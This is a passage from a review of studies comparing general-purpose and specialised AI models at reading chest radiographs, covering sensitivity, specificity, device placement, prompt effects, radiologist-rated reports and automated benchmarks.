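A doctor who followed up every pneumothorax GPT-4o reported would check about ten patients for each real one. Its negative answers would also help little, lowering the chance of a pneumothorax from 5% to about 3%. The real figures could be better if most of the hospital's other films were normal, since healthy lungs may cause fewer false alarms than diseased ones.

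ChatGPT-5, a later model, made far fewer false alarms, although on easier films. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 190 films of children with a pneumothorax and 190 normal films of children of similar age and sex. Its specificity was 96–98%, depending on the prompt, and its sensitivity was 57–61%. When it found a pneumothorax, it named the correct side more than 96% of the time.

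With a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 97% and a prevalence of 5%, about half the alarms would be correct. But Wang and colleagues excluded films that were of poor quality, contained tubes or showed other lung disease. An emergency department cannot exclude such patients, and skin folds, tubes or diseased lungs could cause false alarms that Wang and colleagues could not have measured.

ChatGPT-5 was much less sensitive to small pneumothoraces than to large ones. With the 3 cm limit separating the two, it found 18–22% of the small ones and 75–79% of the large ones. British guidelines instead measure the gap at the level of the hilum, where the main vessels enter the lung, and set the limit at 2 cm. By that definition, the same answers gave a sensitivity of 41–46% for small pneumothoraces and 85–88% for large ones. Sensitivity for small pneumothoraces is therefore hard to compare between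 studies that define size differently. Wang and colleagues cite a large comparison of specialised commercial products in which sensitivity also often fell as the abnormality got smaller.

### Heart size, oedema and effusion

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on commercial models from the GPT-5 generation. It used three sets of 1,500 CheXpert films, one each for cardiomegaly, pulmonary oedema and pleural effusion. Half the films in each set showed the finding, and each set had equal numbers of men and women. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "present" or "absent" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A program designed to agree more closely with radiologists' readings of the images derived the reference labels from the original reports.

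| Model | Oedema: sensitivity | Oedema: specificity | Effusion: sensitivity | Effusion: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | at least 97.7% | 42% | at least 97.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 46% | 40% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 24% | 67% | 80% |

GPT-5.4 almost never reported oedema, while Gemini reported it on three quarters of the films without oedema. For cardiomegaly, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 29%, while Gemini had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 45%.

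GPT-5.4 nevertheless had the highest area under the curve for all three findings: 0.86 for cardiomegaly, 0.84 for oedema and 0.88 for effusion. The other two models ranged from 0.70 to 0.77. Haupt and colleagues calculated these values from the models' confidence ratings. GPT-5.4 answered "absent" for nearly every film with oedema, but it tended to give that answer a lower confidence rating than it did on films without oedema. A hospital with enough labelled films could therefore set its own threshold on the ratings, as it would with a classifier, but a doctor who relied on the answer alone would still miss almost every case of oedema.

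Haupt and colleagues quote published areas under the curve for CheXNeXt, a specialised classifier, of 0.83 for cardiomegaly, 0.92 for oedema and 0.90 for effusion. Radiologists in the CheXNeXt study scored 0.89, 0.91 and 0.90. GPT-5.4's results are close to these except for oedema, but the films and labels were different. Haupt and colleagues left out films with more than one of their three findings, which probably made the task easier than ordinary reading.

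Differences between the sexes were mostly small. All three models had a higher area under the curve for cardiomegaly in men than in women, by 0.01 to 0.03. The clearest gaps were in false alarms. Gemini's specificity for cardiomegaly was 49% in men and 41% in women, and Claude's for oedema was 50% and 42%.

### Specialised systems on the same films

Two studies compared general-purpose models with systems trained on medical images, using the same films. *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework* (Khovanova, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested detection of lung nodules 6 to 30 mm across. CT scans had confirmed which films showed a nodule and which were normal. All nine systems processed 83 of the films, 38 with a nodule and 45 without.

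| System | Type | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Trained on biomedical images and captions | 74% | 69% | 71% |
| MedRAX | Language model that uses chest X-ray tools | 55% | 84% | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose | 32% | 93% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | General-purpose | 32% | 84% | 60% |
| CXR-LLaVA | Specialised report generator | 8% | 96% | 55% |
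| XrayGPT | Specialised chatbot | 50% | 51% | 51% |

No difference in accuracy between systems was statistically significant, and with 83 films only a very large difference would have been. Khovanova and colleagues also picked the thresholds for BiomedCLIP and MedRAX that worked best on these films, which gave those two systems an advantage over the models that answered only yes or no. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two leading systems are more accurate than the others. CXR-LLaVA and XrayGPT, both from 2023, were trained on chest films but scored below every general-purpose model in the test, so such training does not guarantee good performance. The best dedicated nodule detectors that Khovanova and colleagues cite, tested in other studies, reach sensitivities of 77–88% and specificities of 89–96%.

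Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, used more films and found much larger differences. They tested open models, whose weights anyone can download, on seven findings, with 432 films showing each finding and 432 without it. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces. Lingshu, a version of the same model that other developers trained further on medical material, detected 67% of them, and MedGemma detected 38%. HuatuoGPT-Vision, another medical version of Qwen2.5-VL, also detected none, so medical training alone was not enough to correct the failure.

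The labels in that collection come from reports, and some of the films show a pneumothorax that doctors had already drained. Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test on 864 films from the collection that Chetla and colleagues used, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. Lingshu found 86% of them and wrongly reported one on 25% of the other films. MedGemma found 47%, with false alarms on 5%. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision again found none, even among the 144 largest pneumothoraces. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters found only 19 of 432 in the first set of films.

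Qwen2.5-VL's explanations sounded competent. In one example, it correctly described a pneumothorax as a clear space between the lung and the chest wall, then reported no such space. Yet Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and it could detect signs of pneumothorax, so the model was losing some of the image's information before it answered. GPT-5.4's results for oedema suggest something similar, but researchers outside OpenAI cannot inspect its internal activity to check.

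An average over several findings can hide such failures. MedGemma had the best overall accuracy in the study, at 70%. It detected 95% of atelectasis cases, but it also reported atelectasis on 68% of the films without it.

### Tubes and catheters

After inserting a tube or catheter, doctors usually order a chest film to check where it ends. They already know the device is there, so a model that only detects it is of little use to them. Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, tested both detection and position assessment on films from RANZCR CLiP, a public collection in which experts had labelled the devices and their positions. They randomly sampled 5,000 films and analysed the 4,813 that GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had all processed.

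The study covered four devices. An endotracheal tube carries air into the windpipe, a nasogastric tube runs through the nose to the stomach, a central venous catheter ends in or near the large vein above the heart, and a Swan-Ganz catheter passes through the heart into the artery to the lungs. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity, for detecting the device's presence.

| Device | Films with it | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
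|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endotracheal tube | 1,276 | 53.4% / 82.2% | 91.2% / 88.7% | 58.3% / 91.2% |
| Nasogastric tube | 1,251 | 39.5% / 81.6% | 44.1% / 82.8% | 56.8% / 85.5% |
| Central venous catheter | 4,707 | 63.1% / 17.0% | 85.0% / 8.5% | 46.9% / 28.3% |
| Swan-Ganz catheter | 120 | 24.2% / 89.5% | 8.3% / 99.2% | 1.7% / 98.9% |

Gemini was good at detecting endotracheal tubes, but no model did well across all four devices. The specificities for central venous catheters are surprisingly low. A likely cause is that only three of the 4,813 films had no device at all, so almost every film without a central venous catheter contained some other tube or line that a model could mistake for one. Güzel and colleagues instead attribute the low specificities to how common the catheters are, since 98% of the films contain one and specificity rose to 64–70% on 200 films from PadChest, a Spanish collection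 where only about half do. Their explanation is less likely because prevalence does not directly affect specificity and the models read each film separately.

None of the three models reliably detected misplaced devices. Of 347 misplaced central venous catheters, Gemini flagged 101, GPT-4o 55 and Claude 7. Of 38 misplaced nasogastric tubes, Gemini flagged 5, GPT-4o 7 and Claude none. Gemini flagged six of the ten misplaced endotracheal tubes, but it also called 78% of the correctly placed ones abnormal. Claude's accuracy on endotracheal tube position was 99.2%, but it found none of the ten misplaced tubes because it called every tube normal or did not report it. It did so even though only its prompt included an instruction to answer "abnormal" when in doubt.

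Two radiologists read 377 of the films without seeing the labels or the models' answers. Güzel and colleagues chose this subset to include more misplaced devices. They compared the radiologists with the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 50%. Both radiologists scored 97% for detecting the presence of an endotracheal tube, and the best model scored 84%. For nasogastric tubes, the radiologists scored at least 95% and the best model scored 69%.

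The two radiologists also found position harder, scoring 57–75% depending on the device, against 43–55% for the models. They agreed only modestly about nasogastric tubes (a kappa of 0.29). They read the images on laptop screens without zoom, to match roughly what the models received, and would probably have done better on hospital equipment. Both co-wrote the paper, but they did not know the correct answers when reading.

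The models made different kinds of mistakes. On films with only a nasogastric tube, Gemini reported an endotracheal tube instead in 32% of cases, compared with 12% for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude. All three were 9 to 13 percentage points less accurate on films with several devices. Such films are typical of intensive care, and a second reader would be most useful for them.

A smaller study of consecutive patients found the same weakness in judging position. Theocharidou, Tsinaris and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, used 183 films that a Greek hospital had taken after placing central venous catheters. Three radiologists agreed on the correct answers. The catheter tip was in the wrong place on roughly three films in ten. Claude Opus 4, Grok 4.1 and the medical generalist model MedGemma 1.5 classified every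 tip as appropriately placed, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did so for about 98% of films. All five models performed at chance level, while four intensive care doctors had balanced accuracies of 67–85%.

Five of the 183 films also showed signs of pneumothorax, a known complication of inserting these catheters. All five models answered "no" for every film, so they missed all five cases but still had an accuracy of 97%. Five cases are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

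Neither study tested a dedicated device-detection system, and Güzel and colleagues say their conclusions don't apply to such systems. They cite one reader study in which dedicated software raised radiologists' accuracy at identifying misplaced endotracheal tubes from 79.3% to 89.0%.

### Changing the prompt and repeating the question

Güzel and colleagues also tried three prompts on 103 films. GPT-4o found 32% of endotracheal tubes with a short prompt that left out the detailed rules, and 80% with one that told it to reason through each device before answering. Its sensitivity for nasogastric tubes ranged from 24% to 85% across the prompts. The best wording also varied by device. For Swan-Ganz catheters, the short prompt raised Gemini's sensitivity from 20% to 70%.

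Higher sensitivity does not necessarily mean that a model reads the film better. When Kale and Bajwa forced HuatuoGPT-Vision to answer in one word, its sensitivity for nodules rose from almost zero to 79%, but its false-alarm rate rose by nearly as much. The new prompt had mostly made the model more likely to answer "yes". Qwen2.5-VL never gave a positive answer for pneumothorax with any of the four prompts they tried.

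ChatGPT-5 was less affected by wording. Wang and colleagues first asked it whether a pneumothorax was present, then told it to act as an experienced paediatric radiologist, and then as one working in an emergency department. The results did not differ statistically significantly between the three prompts. They also did not change significantly when the first prompt was repeated after 48 hours, or after two months, by which time the website was running version 5.2.

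GPT-4o often changed its answer when asked again. Güzel and colleagues ran it three times on 50 films and found that agreement between runs had a kappa of 0.30 for endotracheal tubes and 0.20 for nasogastric tubes, compared with 0.85 and 0.79 for Claude. Lacaita and colleagues found higher agreement for GPT-4o, 0.75, when they retested it on 100 chest and abdominal films after three months. The settings may explain some of the variation, because Güzel and colleagues used each company's default randomness setting, while Haupt and colleagues set randomness to zero.

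Consistent answers can still be wrong. In the study by Bulut and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 gave the same answer all three times for every large pneumothorax in patients over 12, and so missed the same 41 of 103 each time. GPT-4o's repeated answers on small ones agreed little more than expected by chance. Repeating the question could therefore show a doctor that GPT-4o's answers were unstable, but it would make Gemini's mistakes look more trustworthy.

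### Newer models

The closed models in these studies are all older than the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (Erickson and Salehi, 2026) ran a similar test on some recent open models, with 11 questions about tubes and catheters for each of 500 RANZCR films. Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model, had an average area under the curve of 0.77. It answered "yes" to 65% of the questions, although the correct answer was "yes" for only 13%.

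Clef, a version of the same model that its developers fine-tuned to return a probability for each possible answer, scored 0.81 but said "yes" only 3% of the time, so it must have missed at least seven in ten of the positive answers. As with GPT-5.4, both models ranked films much better than they answered yes-or-no questions. Erickson and Salehi conclude that such probabilities need local calibration before anyone uses them for decisions. The films are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

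The nearest evidence on the newest closed models comes from dermatology. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two photographs of each of 200 skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. With six diagnoses to choose from, one model got 84 right and the other 85, or about 42%. An image-recognition network from 2015, which Lynch had fine-tuned on public skin images for about twenty minutes, got 125 right (62%). The gap could be smaller or larger on chest films, but these results are a reason not to assume that the newest general-purpose models have caught up with specialised ones on medical images.

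## Comparing whole reports side by side with radiologists as judges

A system that detects individual findings fairly well can still write a report that radiologists would not sign, because the report must also place each finding correctly, avoid inventing others and read clearly. The most direct way to compare general-purpose and specialised systems is to have both describe the same films and ask radiologists to judge the results. Four studies published between November 2024 and May 2026 did this. A specialised system did better in all four, but the margins varied widely and some of the study designs favoured the specialised system.

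### M4CXR and GPT-4o

Lee and colleagues used 826 frontal films of adults from Inha University Hospital in South Korea. They excluded portable and poor-quality films and set no quotas for particular diseases. A pre-release version of M4CXR wrote its reports without a prompt, while GPT-4o received each film with the vague request "Tell me more about what is going on?" Two radiologists graded the reports on five criteria. The table shows the share of reports given the best grade, with a range where the two radiologists differed.

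| Best grade | M4CXR | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy "acceptable" | 60.5–62% | 42.5–45% |
| No false or missed finding | 60–62.5% | 37% |
| No location error | 76–77.5% | 36–36.5% |
| No error in the number of lesions | 95% | 89% |
| No hallucination | 65.9% | 40.7–41.2% |

GPT-4o and M4CXR differed most in how often they made location errors. The radiologists found at least one, large or small, in nearly two thirds of GPT-4o's reports and about a quarter of M4CXR's. This fits other researchers' finding that GPT-4o confused left and right when describing obvious abnormalities.

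The "acceptable" grade was fairly lenient. One radiologist gave it to 42.5% of GPT-4o's reports but found only 37% free of false or missed findings, so some of the acceptable reports must have contained an error. The hallucination figures are harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues graded hallucinations by clinical importance but did not define the word, so the criterion may overlap with false findings.

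Both systems did worse on difficult films. Accuracy was 43.2% for M4CXR and 28.5% for GPT-4o on films where several abnormalities overlapped, 52.3% and 31.1% on slightly overexposed films, and 48.7% and 33.4% on films showing unusual anatomy or the effects of surgery. M4CXR was more accurate in all three groups, but Lee and colleagues do not report how many films were in each.

The main figures also do not fit a sample of 826 reports. For example, 62.5% of 826 is 516.25, which is not a whole number. Apart from the hallucination figures, every percentage in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be if the radiologists had graded 200 films, but the paper does not mention a smaller sample. Even with 200 films, an 18-point gap in acceptability would be too large to attribute to chance.

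The radiologists' grading is a bigger concern. They saw the films in random order, but the paper describes no attempt to hide which system had written each report. They had no reference standard, so each relied on their own reading of the film. Both co-wrote the paper with the Deepnoid employee, and one of them, Ro Woon Lee, also decided which films to include.

The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly about false findings, with a kappa of 0.95 for M4CXR and 0.96 for GPT-4o. The specialists in the peer-review study described earlier agreed far less. Clear criteria may explain the difference, but so may shared habits, since both radiologists work in the same department. Their agreement also doesn't rule out bias, because two people who favour the same system will tend to agree.

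### GPT-4V, a specialised model and radiologists

Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained their own report generator on 8.8 million pairs of films and reports from 42 hospitals and tested it on 2,145 films, some from four public collections and some held back from training. Four radiologists rated three reports for each film, one each from the specialised model, a radiologist and GPT-4V. The four took no other part in the study, according to EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*.

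The radiologists accepted a report only if they would endorse it as their own without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the specialised model's reports, 73.3% of radiologist-written reports and 29.6% of GPT-4V's. They also rated their agreement with each report on a version of the RADPEER scale, from 1 (clinically significant discrepancy) to 5 (complete agreement). The median was 4 for the specialised model and 1 for GPT-4V, so at least half of GPT-4V's ratings indicated a clinically significant discrepancy.

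When the radiologists ranked the three reports, they put GPT-4V last in 73.6% of cases and the specialised model first in 60.0%, although the reports written by radiologists were accepted slightly more often. These results are compatible because a report only has to be good enough to be accepted, while even a small advantage can raise its rank. A model that is slightly more thorough than the radiologist on most films and badly wrong on some would produce this pattern. Reports from hospital archives are also at a disadvantage in such a ranking, since they often leave out findings that needed no action.

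AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* gives examples of how the reports differed. For one film, the three radiologists who set the reference standard agreed that cancer had probably spread to the lungs. The specialised model's report suggested the same, the radiologist's suggested tuberculosis, and GPT-4V's suggested oedema or infection. Another patient had a breathing tube, a tube into the stomach and a central catheter. The specialised model identified all three, while AuntMinnie's summary of GPT-4V's report mentions only lung opacities, a possibly enlarged heart and no pneumothorax.

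The remaining example is less favourable to the specialised model. It found a broken left collarbone that the radiologist's report and GPT-4V's both missed, and two of the three reference radiologists confirmed the fracture. But it also reported a pneumothorax that none of the three saw, and mentioned a CT scan it had not been given. GPT-4V reported clear lungs. A patient could be better off with GPT-4V's report, despite the missed fracture, than with one that prompts treatment for a nonexistent pneumothorax.

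In Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Hong says that up to 20% of AI-generated reports contain unsupported statements, citing a study Hong led on a specialised model.

### Gemini 2.5, Harrison.Rad 1, MAIRA-2 and MedRAX

Hong also led a third comparison, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Chest Radiograph Interpretation*. It appeared in the American Journal of Roentgenology on 4 March 2026, according to Amedeo's *Diagnostic Imaging*, a list of new journal articles. Radiologists at Stanford, Mass General Brigham in Boston and Seoul National University Hospital judged four systems' reports on 212 films. The figures for individual systems below come from Mall and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Harrison.Rad 1.

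| System | Share of films on which a reader preferred it | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1 | 39.2–66.5%, depending on the reader | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5.7–9.4%, depending on the reader | 10.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | Not given | 19.3% |
| MedRAX | Not given | 53.8% |

Every reader preferred Harrison.Rad 1 most often. Seah, Harrison.ai's chief medical and AI officer, adds in *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts* that radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of its reports, compared with 16–57% for the other systems. In the RSNA interview, before the paper came out, Hong gave somewhat different figures without naming the systems, with acceptability ranging from 28% to 67% and hallucinations from 5% to 55%.

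The two sets of hallucination figures agree. The acceptability figures probably differ because Hong quotes averages, while Seah quotes individual readers, with 75.5% coming from the most generous one. If so, 67% is the fairer figure for Harrison.Rad 1.

This study adds to the earlier ones by testing a newer general-purpose model and several systems built for chest films. Those systems differed from one another more than they differed from Gemini. If the hallucination rates are shares of the 212 films, Harrison.Rad 1 hallucinated on 12, Gemini on 23, MAIRA-2 on 41 and MedRAX on 114. The 11-film difference between Harrison.Rad 1 and Gemini is about as large as chance alone might produce, but the difference between Gemini and MedRAX is far too large for that.

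The definition of hallucination probably explains part of why Gemini could have the second-lowest hallucination rate and still be the least preferred. If the study used the narrow definition that Hong gave in the interview, Gemini's rate of 10.8% would mean only that it seldom referred to things it had not received. The rate would not measure how many findings Gemini invented or missed.

The preference figures count only first choices, so a system whose report was second best on every film would score zero. Radiologists chose Gemini's reports as best least often, but may still have found them more acceptable than MedRAX's or MAIRA-2's. Hong's 2025 study gives stronger evidence against GPT-4V, because the radiologists ranked every report and put GPT-4V's last.

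MAIRA-2's result may partly reflect the inputs it received. Its developers designed it to use frontal and side views, earlier films and the reason for the examination, according to the supplement to Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026). If it received only a single frontal film, it would probably still have referred to the missing material. If 19 of its 41 hallucinations were of this kind, supplying that material could have put it ahead of Gemini.

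Unlike the other specialised systems, MedRAX is an agent, in which a language model calls separate chest X-ray tools and combines their results into an answer. *RadAgents* (Zhang, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing agents of this kind for merely aggregating what the tools return and for giving explanations based on text alone, without tying them to the image. In such a system, a tool's mistake can pass straight into the report. This is only a possible explanation, because *RadAgents* introduces a competing agent and does not examine MedRAX's reports from Hong's study.

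It is also unclear how far MedRAX counts as specialised, because its tools are specialised but the language model that writes the final text may not be. Neither Harrison.ai nor Hong names the language model used. If it was a general-purpose model, the 53.8% may reflect that model's failings as much as those of the tools. The tools can be useful, as MedRAX shared the highest accuracy in the nodule test by Khovanova and colleagues. However, that test asked a yes-or-no question, which leaves little room for unsupported statements.

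Being an agent does not seem to be the problem in itself. The paper's title refers to one general-purpose model, one domain-specific model and two agents. MAIRA-2 is a single report-writing model, so Harrison.Rad 1 was presumably the other agent. If so, agents had both the lowest and the highest hallucination rates. A hospital choosing between these systems would learn little from the words "specialised" or "agentic" and would have to compare the individual products.

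### The 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge

A much larger group of radiologists has also judged Harrison.Rad 1. Mass General Brigham's *Groundbreaking Healthcare AI Challenge Launches* describes a series of online events where health professionals try and assess AI systems. At the American College of Radiology's 2025 annual meeting, 113 radiologists made 2,840 evaluations of 117 chest radiograph reports. They rated 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports and 79.6% of radiologists' reports as clinically acceptable, according to Mall and colleagues. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results* calls these results preliminary.

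The 65.4% is close to the top of Hong's range, which makes it more credible that radiologists find about two thirds of Harrison.Rad 1's reports acceptable. But the published figures compare its reports only with radiologists' reports, so they don't show how much better it is than a general-purpose model.

Each report received about 24 judgements on average, enough to even out differences in individual taste. The small number of reports is a greater limitation. If Harrison.Rad 1 wrote about half of the 117, a single report that everyone rejected would lower the model's acceptance rate by nearly two percentage points.

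According to a company release on Business Wire, participants judged the reports before learning whether AI or a radiologist had written them. This is better than telling them beforehand, but if they were told after each report, they could have learned to recognise the system's style.

### When the style gives away the source

Hiding the name of a system works only if its reports look like the others. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* tested this by asking experts to pick out AI-generated reports by their language alone, ignoring whether the content was correct. The AI-generated reports covered 300 films from 27 Chinese hospitals. They came from GPT-4o, Janus-Pro (a small general-purpose model from the Chinese company DeepSeek) and Janus-Pro-CXR, a version of Janus-Pro fine-tuned for the study on chest films and reports.

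The experts could hardly tell Janus-Pro-CXR's reports from the originals, but they easily recognised those by GPT-4o and the unmodified Janus-Pro. They then judged the reports' quality, how far they agreed with the originals and whether they were better.

| | Janus-Pro-CXR | Janus-Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 3.22 | 1.57 | 1.70 |
| Average agreement score | 3.10 | 1.66 | 1.74 |
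| Preferred to the original by at least three experts | 15.3% | 2.8% | 5.2% |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled Janus-Pro's scores. Because the base model is the same, this is good evidence that the extra training caused the improvement. It does not show how much of the improvement came from reading the films better and how much from imitating radiologists' language better, since the training taught both. Janus-Pro-CXR had trained on 11,156 other films from the same hospitals, so it could have learned their reporting habits.

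The same difficulty probably affects the other studies, and blinding the raters might not solve it. Lim and colleagues did so, but they compared only medical models and radiologists. A chatbot's answer with a friendly introduction, general explanations and advice to see a doctor would stand out even to blinded raters. Those who expected chatbots to read films badly might mark it down, perhaps without realising it.

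Style can be a fair reason to reject a report, though. A radiologist who has to rewrite a rambling answer saves no time, even if every finding in it is right. Acceptability is therefore a reasonable measure of how useful a draft is, but a poor measure of how well the system read the film. In an editorial on Hong's 2025 study, summarised by AuntMinnie, Brent Little of the Mayo Clinic suggested that developers should try to improve on current reports, for example by adding graphics and severity scores, instead of imitating them. Raters who reward familiar reports would probably penalise such changes.

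Style alone is unlikely to explain GPT-4V's result in Hong's study. The agreement score measures clinical discrepancies, and raters would have had to rate many minor disagreements as serious to produce a median of 1. The lists of findings that Zhou and colleagues obtained from GPT-4V also support this conclusion, without any comparison of reports.

When reports are shown together, raters can use one to check another, and blinding does not prevent this. If one report mentions a fracture and another does not, the rater can see the omission, whereas a radiologist who saw only the second report might accept it. Side-by-side rating therefore tends to expose missed findings, which lowers the ratings of models that miss many. In this respect it may be more accurate than rating reports one at a time, when a rater can mistake a fluent report for a complete one. In Carey's article, Hong raised a similar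 worry about everyday use, that some radiologists may not have enough training to doubt what an AI system writes.

### Could a fairer test reverse the results?

The most obvious objection to the M4CXR study is its vague prompt. Lee and colleagues chose it because ChatGPT's safeguards blocked direct requests for an interpretation, and they acknowledge that a more direct prompt might have produced better answers. The wording could matter a lot, since it strongly affected GPT-4o's detection of breathing tubes in the device study by Güzel and colleagues.

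A prompt asking for a structured report on the lungs, heart, bones and devices would probably have reduced GPT-4o's omissions and made its answers look more professional. Using such a prompt and blinding the raters might have closed the 17- to 18-point gap in acceptability. That gap would disappear if the radiologists had wrongly accepted about 9% of M4CXR's reports and wrongly rejected about 9% of GPT-4o's, which is conceivable when raters know the source. The 40-point gap in location is much harder to explain by the prompt or the lack of blinding, because a vague question might lead a model to leave out a shadow but should not lead it to put the shadow in the wrong lung.

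The mix of cases could also change the size of the gap. In Hong's 2025 study, 190 films showed a pneumothorax and 149 showed air under the skin, which usually follows injury or surgery. If those counts refer to the full set of 2,145 films, they amount to about 9% and 7%, far more than in routine practice. A model that overlooks abnormalities does worse on a test set with so much serious disease. The invented figures below show how large this effect can be.

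| | Accepted if film is normal | Accepted if film is abnormal | Overall, 30% of films normal | Overall, 80% of films normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model | 85% | 60% | 67.5% | 80% |
| General-purpose model | 80% | 10% | 31% | 66% |

The gap shrinks from 36.5 points to 14, although neither model has changed. This may be one reason the gap was smaller in the M4CXR study, which set no disease quotas, than in Hong's, although the general-purpose models and the definitions of acceptability also differed. The smaller gap would be falsely reassuring, since the general-purpose model in the example still fails on nine out of ten abnormal films. Case mix could reverse the result only if the general-purpose model did better on normal films, which could happen if the specialised model often reported abnormalities in healthy patients.

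The developers' involvement is a problem mainly because they can choose the films, the prompt and the competing model before anyone rates a report. Hong's team built the model it was testing and compared it with GPT-4V in a paper that appeared ten months after GPT-4o's release. But its four raters had no other role in the study, and they accepted radiologists' reports at a normal rate, so they were not strict with everything. Biased ratings are unlikely to have created the 41-point gap, because the raters would have had to misjudge roughly a fifth of each model's reports. A newer competing model or a better prompt would probably have narrowed it.

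The studies are not fully independent of one another, because Hong led two of them and Ro Woon Lee, who chose and graded films in the M4CXR study, co-authored Hong's 2025 paper. The 2026 comparison deserves more weight on this point, because its raters came from three hospitals and all preferred the same system. Mall and colleagues call it independent, but its detailed figures became public through the winning company's own accounts. A company can quote only its most favourable numbers and still be accurate, as Seah did with "up to 75.5%". Selective quotation could exaggerate Harrison.Rad 1's lead, but it is very unlikely to have created it, because the reader who liked the system least still chose it for 39.2% of films and no reader chose Gemini for more than 9.4%.

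None of the four studies tested a general-purpose model newer than Gemini 2.5, and this is the objection most likely to overturn their results, because a later model could outperform the specialised systems they tested. However, newer versions do not always read films better, as GPT-5.4's poor results for oedema showed. The specialised systems have also been updated, with Harrison.Rad 1.5 replacing the version that radiologists judged in 2025 and 2026.

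## Comparing models on large automatically scored benchmarks

Reader studies are slow, and a few hundred films are too few to measure small differences. A benchmark helps with both problems by using software to score models' reports against reference reports for a fixed set of films. If a model gets half its reports right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way with 212 films and about 1 with 10,000. Researchers can also run dozens of models on the same films, test new versions as they come out, and split the results by hospital or type of film.

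The main drawback of automatic scoring is that it leaves out the radiologist's judgement. The software can't check a disputed finding against the film or assess whether a draft report would save anyone time. Adding films doesn't solve this, because a flaw in the scoring affects a set of 10,000 films just as much as a set of 200.

### The ReXrank Challenge

The ReXrank Challenge ran from December 2024 to March 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested eight new submissions and 16 models from an existing leaderboard, scoring the findings sections that these systems generated for 10,000 private ReXGradient studies from 67 American sites. The results list the only general-purpose entry as GPT4V, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) state in *ReXrank*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, that they ran the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

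The table shows GPT-4o and five of the specialised and medical models. FineRadScore is converted to its original scale, the average severity (from 1 to 4) of the worst error in each report, so lower is better. For the other scores, higher is better.

| Model | FineRadScore | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 2.11 | 0.532 | 0.202 | 0.210 |
| MAIRA-2 | 2.11 | 0.531 | 0.187 | 0.205 |
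| MoERad-IU | 2.14 | 0.494 | 0.247 | 0.227 |
| CXRMate | 2.15 | 0.550 | 0.174 | 0.169 |
| GPT-4o (listed as GPT4V) | 2.34 | 0.497 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| LLM-CXR | 3.07 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.043 |

The size of GPT-4o's deficit depends on the metric. Its BLEU score is about a third of MedVersa's, but its GREEN score is 93% of MedVersa's and slightly higher than that of MoERad-IU, which leads on BLEU and RadGraph F1. On FineRadScore, GPT-4o ranks third from last but is only 0.23 points behind the leader on a four-point scale. BLEU probably exaggerates the deficit, since GPT-4o had no training in radiologists' wording.

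GREEN's more favourable result didn't hold across all three public collections on which Zhang and colleagues also tested the models. On IU-Xray, from Indiana, GPT-4o's GREEN score was 0.651, higher than MedVersa's 0.631. On MIMIC-CXR, GPT-4o scored 0.161 and MedVersa 0.374. MedVersa had been trained on MIMIC-CXR, which may explain part of that gap. But GPT-4o was also well behind on CheXpert Plus (0.152 against 0.243), although only 62 studies in that collection had a findings section to compare.

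The Indiana films (IU-Xray) show much less disease. On the *RadMatch* error score, which adds up missed and false findings, a blank report scores 0.65 on IU-Xray, 2.86 on MIMIC-CXR and 3.16 on CheXpert Plus. GPT-4o therefore looks competitive on GREEN mainly where there is little to find. This fits the earlier test, in which GPT-4o recognised every normal film but missed most of the abnormalities.

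GPT-4o also had some disadvantages. Its prompt asked for findings and an impression but did not give the reason for the examination, which MAIRA-2 can take into account. The teams that submitted models could prepare them for the task, but nobody prepared GPT-4o. The scoring may have favoured GPT-4o, because it was also used to calculate FineRadScore. If it scored its own reports too generously, the effect was too small to lift it above 22nd place.

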